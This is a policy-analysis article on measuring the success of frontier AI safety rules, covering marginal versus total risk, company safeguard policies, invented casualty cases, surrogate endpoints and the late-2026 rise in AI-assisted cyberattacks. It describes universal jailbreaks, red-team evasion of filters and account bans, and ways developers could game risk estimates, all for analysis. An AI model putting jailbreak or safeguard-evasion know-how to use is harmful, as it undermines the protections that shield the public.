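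Anthropic then used one of its models to search the contractors' messages for harmful biology. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety tests, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the lapse had raised real-world risk, but it now considered other undiscovered gaps more likely. No outsider testing the public models could have found the mistake in February's rating.

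### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI applies its own safeguard standard by default but allows an exception. According to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company has verifiably released a similarly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's.

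In the three-company example, A could use such a clause to weaken its safeguards until they were only slightly better than C's. If all attackers switch freely, they already use C, so the total doesn't change. If half of them stay with A, expected successes rise from 0.195 to nearly 0.27 per year. OpenAI therefore can't confirm that the overall risk is unchanged unless it knows how many attackers would switch, and nobody has measured that.

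It would also need to know how good the competitor's safeguards are. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, an earlier comparison of four developers, found that Google DeepMind had published almost no information about its safeguards against biological misuse. xAI mentioned "filters" without explaining what they were or how well they worked. Outside testing can provide some of this information, but only after the competitor's release.

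A regulator would at least learn from OpenAI's public acknowledgement that the standard had changed. Anthropic's policy provides more regular information through its Risk Reports, but its unconditional commitments are now weaker. Google and Meta also take rivals into account. Google says that whether it adopts some measures may depend on whether others do, and Meta counts only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that existing tools, including other companies' models, do not already make possible.

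### For and against marginal risk

The best argument for marginal reasoning is that it focuses on what a decision would change. If a company withholds a model and every attacker uses an equally good one instead, the public loses the model's benefits and gains no safety. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed standard could hold back careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards.

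Another argument for Anthropic's rewrite concerns honesty. Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about the rewrite but became more positive. They thought that keeping the old promise would have left Anthropic to either pause and fall behind or use the exception, which would have given it a reason to understate its marginal risk. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since this could trigger very costly safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments, even if people thought they were binding.

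Critics can reply that all five companies in the earlier example could make the same argument, and each would be right about its own model. The argument also takes rivals' behaviour as fixed. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible warning that might have prompted collective action, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable while still justifying a release would not get the same reaction. Thezvi argues that Anthropic's progress pushes competitors, especially OpenAI, to move faster. If so, a company's marginal effect on risk includes some of the risk from its rivals' models.

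Another flaw of marginal risk as a measure of a rule's success is that it can fall while the public becomes less safe. If a rival publishes an equally capable model with no safeguards, the total risk rises but developer A's marginal risk drops to zero, so a regulator tracking only A's marginal risk would record an improvement.

Marginal reasoning makes sense for a single developer deciding about one release when rivals' models can no longer be recalled, but less so for a legislature, which can bind several developers at once and so prevent harm that none of them could prevent alone. Anthropic writes that its industry-wide recommendations would work best if third parties oversaw all the relevant frontier developers. Williams and Freund replied in March that the company should therefore push harder for regulation. In June, Anthropic (2026) published legislative proposals, mainly for the US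 federal government.

### What a regulator can observe and change

| Risk | What a regulator can observe | What a rule that binds only some developers can change |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Safeguard tests, uplift trials and incidents at each developer, given access to its records | The risk from each developer it binds |
| Marginal | Comparisons between models already in use | The bound developer's share, which also moves whenever a rival releases a model |
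| Total | Which models offer a given capability, and which of them is easiest to misuse | Harm from attackers who need a bound developer's model or would not switch away from it |

Absolute risk is the fairest measure to judge a developer by, because the developer controls most of it. To learn whether the public is safer, a regulator also has to test models from companies the rule doesn't cover, as the UK and US institutes did with Kimi K3. For each dangerous capability, it could publish a measure of how hard it is to bypass the safeguards on the least-guarded model that has it. In the three-company example, that measure would stay the same when A improved its safeguards and rise when C did.

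A rule can lower total risk further by covering more developers. California's revenue threshold lets a smaller company avoid the main duties even if anyone can download its model. Extending those duties to smaller companies would affect future releases but not model weights people have already downloaded.

Defences outside the models work regardless of which developers a rule covers. A hospital that has patched its network is harder to attack, whether the attacker uses Kimi K3 or a jailbroken Claude, so a rule that speeds up patching can lower the total risk even if it binds no AI developer.

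## The candidate outcomes compared on hard cases

Residual risk, access and time are different parts of the same calculation. For example, better filters and faster patching can both prevent attacks, but a regulator who measures only one may learn nothing about the other.

To find the harm that a dangerous capability adds over a period, an analyst first lists every route by which attackers could reach it, such as a public model behind filters, an approved account, a stolen copy or an open-weight model. For each route, the analyst needs the rate of attempts *a*, the damage from a success *D*, the chance of success *s*, and the chance *n* that the same attackers would have had without the model. All four can change over time:

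Added harm = Σ ∫ a(t) × D(t) × [s(t) − n(t)] dt

The sum (Σ) runs over the routes, and each attempt counts once, under the route the attacker uses. For people who would never have tried without the model, *n* is zero.

This is arithmetic, not a finding about AI. It extends the uplift model to several routes and changing conditions, and each candidate outcome has a place in it:

- Access mainly sets *a*, although attackers who lose one route may move to another.
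- Safeguards set *s*, by using up attackers' time.
- Outside defences lower *D* or the chance of success.
- The lags set how long each condition lasts.

On any one route, halving the attempts, the damage, the uplift or the duration halves the added harm, so asking whether access matters more than safeguards in general makes little sense. In the invented example, with 20 attempts per year and 1,000 deaths per successful attempt, the guarded model adds 52 expected deaths per year and the unguarded one adds 302. A rule that keeps the safeguards working for one more month saves about 21 lives, if nothing else changes.

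### Five cases

The cases below use the same invented figures. The average chance of success is 0.34% without a model, 0.60% with the guarded model and 1.85% with the unguarded one. The last column shows all expected deaths in a year, including the 68 that would occur without AI. It is calculated as if risk changes as soon as conditions do, which probably overstates the deaths a short lapse would cause.

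| Case | Capability score | Developer's residual risk | Access | Exposure window | Expected deaths in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores double and safeguards keep pace | Doubles | Almost unchanged | Unchanged | None | 121, up from 120 |
| Scores stand still, and someone publishes a universal jailbreak that the developer fixes after two months | Unchanged | Rises until the fix | Same users, but the filters no longer stop them | Two months | 162, up from 120 |
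| A thief steals a model limited to vetted defenders and posts it online | Unchanged | Rises only if the estimate covers theft | Official list unchanged, but anyone can get a copy | Open until defences are ready | 370, up from 68 |
| An open model catches up after five months, and defences are ready after four | Unchanged | Low, but leaves out the open model | Anyone, from the fifth month | None | 85 |
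| An open model catches up after five months, and defences are ready after eight | Unchanged | Low, but leaves out the open model | Anyone, from the fifth month | Three months | 165 |
| Stricter filters lower misuse but block vaccine research | Unchanged | Falls | Same users, but researchers get less help | Longer, if defenders needed the vaccine | 68, when looser filters would have led to 60 |

**Scores double.** Suppose the new model doubles an attacker's chance of success without safeguards at every length of attempt. With safeguards in place, an attacker spends two weeks on evasion for each week of useful work, up from one with the old model. Someone who persists for a year therefore gets four months of work done instead of six, and the average chance of success is 0.61%. A legislator who looked only at the score would think the danger had doubled. The higher score is still a reason for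 concern, because if the safeguards failed for a whole year, expected deaths would be 740 instead of 370.

**A jailbreak appears.** A new jailbreak changes the residual risk estimate only if someone recalculates it. In the safety case that Clymer and colleagues describe, testers keep looking for weaknesses after release, including on social media and black markets, and the developer retrains its model and filters every day on the jailbreaks it finds. A company that assessed the risk only once, before release, would still be reporting 120 deaths, and its user count wouldn't have changed either.

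**A thief takes the model.** The theft doesn't change the developer's list of approved defenders. Expected deaths rise to 113 if the thief shares the model with only three of the 20 attackers, and to 370 if the thief posts it online. A copy posted online stays dangerous until outside defences catch up, whereas a jailbroken model is just as dangerous but only until its developer fixes it.

**An open model catches up.** The models are identical in both versions, and all 80 extra deaths result from when the defences are ready. A regulator who measured only the diffusion lag would record five months in both. The calculation assumes that filters protect the original model until the open one arrives, and that "ready" defences leave attackers no better off than they would be without AI.

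**Filters block vaccine research.** If a successful attack always kills 1,000 people, the stricter filters cut expected deaths from 120 to 68 per year. But if researchers under the looser filters would have used the model to develop a vaccine that halved the deaths per attack, expected deaths under those filters would have been 60, eight fewer than under the stricter ones. The two policies lead to the same expected deaths if the vaccine cuts deaths per attack by about 43%. The added-harm formula would leave out this loss if the analyst used the same *D* for the world with the model and the world without it. A regulator should compare total expected harm under each policy, and ideally also count the natural infections that a vaccine would prevent.

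Residual risk gives the best guidance when one developer's safeguards determine the result. The exposure window is more useful once the capability is outside that developer's control. In the vaccine case, neither is enough without an estimate of how much the filters hinder defenders.

### When can a measurement stand in for harm?

Medical researchers often face a similar problem. Waiting for patients to recover or die can take years, so they measure an earlier outcome, called a surrogate endpoint. *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Molenberghs, 2023) lists candidates such as bone density for fractures and eye pressure for eyesight.

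A surrogate has to do more than move with the disease. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed that a test of whether a treatment changes the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it changes the real outcome. As Molenberghs summarises them, Prentice's criteria come to four conditions:

1. The treatment changes the real outcome.
2. The treatment changes the surrogate.
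3. The surrogate is related to the real outcome.
4. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate result, knowing whether the patient had the treatment tells them nothing more about the real outcome.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. It requires the treatment's whole effect on the outcome to pass through the surrogate, with no side effects that help or harm the patient in some other way.

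The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a famous case of a treatment with such side effects. It started in 1987 and tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent sudden death. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, 755 patients received one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, and 743 received a placebo. The researchers had first checked that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, so the treatment looked good on the surrogate outcome from the start.

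After an average of ten months, 63 of the patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of those on the placebo (3.5%) (Journal Watch, 1991). The drugs did suppress the extra beats, so doctors who looked only at heartbeats would have concluded that the treatment was working. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* explains that heart problems which occurred about equally often in both groups were more likely to kill patients on the drugs.

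CAST doesn't show that surrogates always mislead. The flecainide review argues that doctors later applied the trial's result too broadly, to people with heart conditions it had not studied. Researchers need to check a surrogate for each kind of treatment and patient. Likewise, a measure of AI safeguards that they have checked in only one field needs checking in others.

### Evasion cost and lags as surrogates

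Evasion cost meets some of Prentice's conditions. Testers can confirm that a safeguard raises it, and attackers who lose more time should succeed less often. But a safeguard can affect harm in ways evasion cost doesn't capture. The safeguard may send attackers to another model or stop a defender from fixing a flaw. It may also make a developer confident enough to release a more capable model.

The invented example shows how much that last effect could matter. If the developer doubles the evasion cost and keeps the old model, expected deaths fall from 120 to 68. If it doubles the evasion cost but releases the model that is twice as helpful to attackers, expected deaths rise slightly, to 121. A regulator who measured only evasion cost would record the same success both times. This is a good reason to report evasion cost together with the unguarded model's capability, though neither figure alone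 is a fair basis for judging a rule.

A longer diffusion lag has a similar weakness, since it lowers harm only if defenders use the time. Shortening the mitigation lag can also cause harm. In November 2026, US policymakers were dealing with outages that seemed to come partly from the rush to patch flaws found by AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). If a hospital installs a fix within a day and loses its computer system for a week as a result, its short mitigation lag doesn't reflect that serious problem.

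The exposure window is a closer measure of harm because it depends on both attackers and defenders, but a regulator still has to combine it with the expected harm per month.

CAST could expose a bad surrogate because it had a control group and enough deaths to compare. Nobody can run such a trial on mass-casualty attacks, so for biological weapons the link between these measures and harm will still rest partly on argument. Cyberattacks are common enough for a better test. Investigators could record which models criminals used and check whether attacks shifted away from those with higher evasion costs. Such a shift would support using evasion cost in cybersecurity, but would be weaker evidence for biology, where attackers need different skills and far more time.

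### What the rise in cyberattacks can show

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps organisations defend against cyberattacks, provided a partial check on 24 November 2026. In its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), three officials reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using agentic offensive frameworks, programs that let an AI model carry out an attack over many steps. Developers had originally built these programs for authorised security testing.

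Attackers ran the frameworks on cheap open models or bought access to other models from illegal resellers. The officials wrote that none of the weaknesses were new and that standard security practice could have prevented nearly all of the attacks they had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

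If that account is right, several of the measures would have missed the change. Stronger filters on the best closed models would not have stopped people who used open ones. A developer's count of approved customers would have left out those who bought access from a reseller. The capability scores of frontier models were not a good guide either, because attackers often used older models. CyberScoop reported that Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation in which an AI agent, given only rudimentary instructions, found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

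The exposure window fits the NCSC's account better. Attackers had capable models without effective safeguards, and the window was still open because many organisations had not applied the available mitigations for known weaknesses.

The report is still weak evidence about how much harm AI caused. The NCSC gave no count and had no comparison group. These attacks are noisy and so easy to detect, and organisations that have read about AI attacks may be more likely to look for and report them. The frameworks may also have mattered more than any change in the models.

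Security companies' figures support the claim that attacks increased, but give less clear evidence about damage. Most of the 16 firms in a Reuters survey reported a sharp rise in breaches in October, and many put it at 30% to 100% (*Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, Claims Journal, 2026). Sophos and Huntress had about as many incidents as a year earlier. Rapid7's count rose by 41%, but its number of severe incidents stayed level. In the formula's terms, *a* seems to have risen for most firms, while the average *D* may have fallen for some. Each firm sees only its own customers. Firms that sell protection also benefit from alarming news, although Sophos, Huntress and Rapid7 had the same incentive and reported less alarming figures.

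Harm data also arrived late. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported on 22 September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. According to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, experts on 3 November had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws found. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the increase in AI-assisted attacks to September. A legislator judging the rules on the evidence available in early November might have concluded that defenders were keeping up.

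By 1 December, the agency was warning about the next increase in capability. Two models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If attackers have to wait several months for an open model that can do the same, the November figures are little help in predicting the harm that model will cause.

### Did the rule cause the improvement?

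Even a real fall in expected harm would not prove that a law had worked, because developers were strengthening their safeguards before the laws applied. Clymer and colleagues noted that by May 2025 Anthropic had introduced stronger safeguards, which it calls ASL-3, for its latest model. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began that August, and California's law took effect the following January. The fortyfold rise that the UK institute found in the time needed to break biological safeguards also came from models released before California's law took effect.

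A before-and-after comparison would give a law credit for a trend that had already started. Suppose testers needed seven hours to break a model when a law took effect, and that this time had been doubling every six months. On that trend, they would need 28 hours a year later. If they actually needed 30, the total increase would be 23 hours, but only two of those would be beyond the trend, and even those two could be due to chance.

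A regulator can also give a law too little credit. Companies may improve their safeguards early because they expect the law, and a regulator who counted only changes after the start date would miss those improvements. A law can also stop companies from weakening their safeguards, and a graph of those safeguards would then stay flat when it would otherwise have fallen.

Many countries, like US states, get much the same models, so comparing them is unlikely to settle the matter. The available comparisons of national rules also tend to measure something else. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), for example, scores what the policies of seven countries and the EU provide on paper, but does not estimate their results.

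California's revenue threshold offers a slightly better comparison. A regulator could check whether safeguards improved faster at developers just above $500 million than at those just below. But there are very few such companies, and they differ in more than revenue. Records of individual decisions may be more informative, provided someone is able to read them. If a company's files show that it delayed a model planned for March to fix a filter because the law required an adequacy review, the regulator has evidence of one change the law caused.

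### How companies could game the measures

Rewarding low capability scores would encourage weak testing, and the other measures have similar problems.

| Measure | Ways to improve the figure without reducing harm | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Residual risk | Hire weak testers, test better safeguards than customers get, or leave out a route to harm | An auditor who can see the test records and the safeguards in live use |
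| Access | Count organisations instead of people, call barely checked users "vetted", or ignore resold accounts | An auditor with account records, and testers who try to get in under false identities |
| Diffusion lag | Define the capability so narrowly that open models seem to lack it | A public institute that gives every new open model the same tests |
| Mitigation lag and exposure window | Announce a capability late, or date a fix from its publication | An auditor with the developer's internal test dates, and a cyber agency that surveys unpatched systems |

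Some of these distortions could be hard to spot. In the evaluation that Clymer and colleagues propose, when a tester triggers an account ban, the developer adds a delay to the tester's recorded time instead of enforcing the ban, because constant bans would waste testers' time. A separate team estimates how long a banned attacker would need to get a new account, and experts have to judge the methods that are illegal to try. If a tester would have been banned ten times, a delay of one day per ban adds ten days to the recorded time, while a delay of one week adds 70. A developer could make its safeguards look much stronger without changing them by choosing the longer delay.

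How a developer pays its testers also affects the risk estimate. Clymer and colleagues want testers to push the estimate as high as they can, which gives the testers a reason to find every weakness. A developer that wanted a lower estimate could pay them by the hour, whether or not they found anything.

A threat left out of a risk estimate is harder to notice than a weak test. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. An estimate can therefore be too low because nobody thought of a particular misuse, and an auditor who checked only the arithmetic would not find the mistake.

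Outside auditors can catch some of this, but they currently depend heavily on the companies they examine. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether it is published. They propose four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches only the lowest, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors could rule out serious deception by a company only at the highest level, which is not yet feasible.

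The same paper recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, choose their own measures, and work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. It also proposes a body to oversee the auditors. These are sensible protections for any figure that could block a product launch. The paper also recommends that audit findings lapse when their assumptions stop being true, because a change to a model or its software can make a finding misleading within days. A residual risk estimate, for example, should lapse when someone publishes a universal jailbreak.

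Audits of developers can't verify everything a regulator needs. An auditor inside Anthropic or OpenAI could check when a capability first appeared and whether the filters were running, but not how many hospitals had installed a patch or what people were doing with a downloaded model. Public agencies would have to collect that data, starting before a rule takes effect so that they have a baseline.
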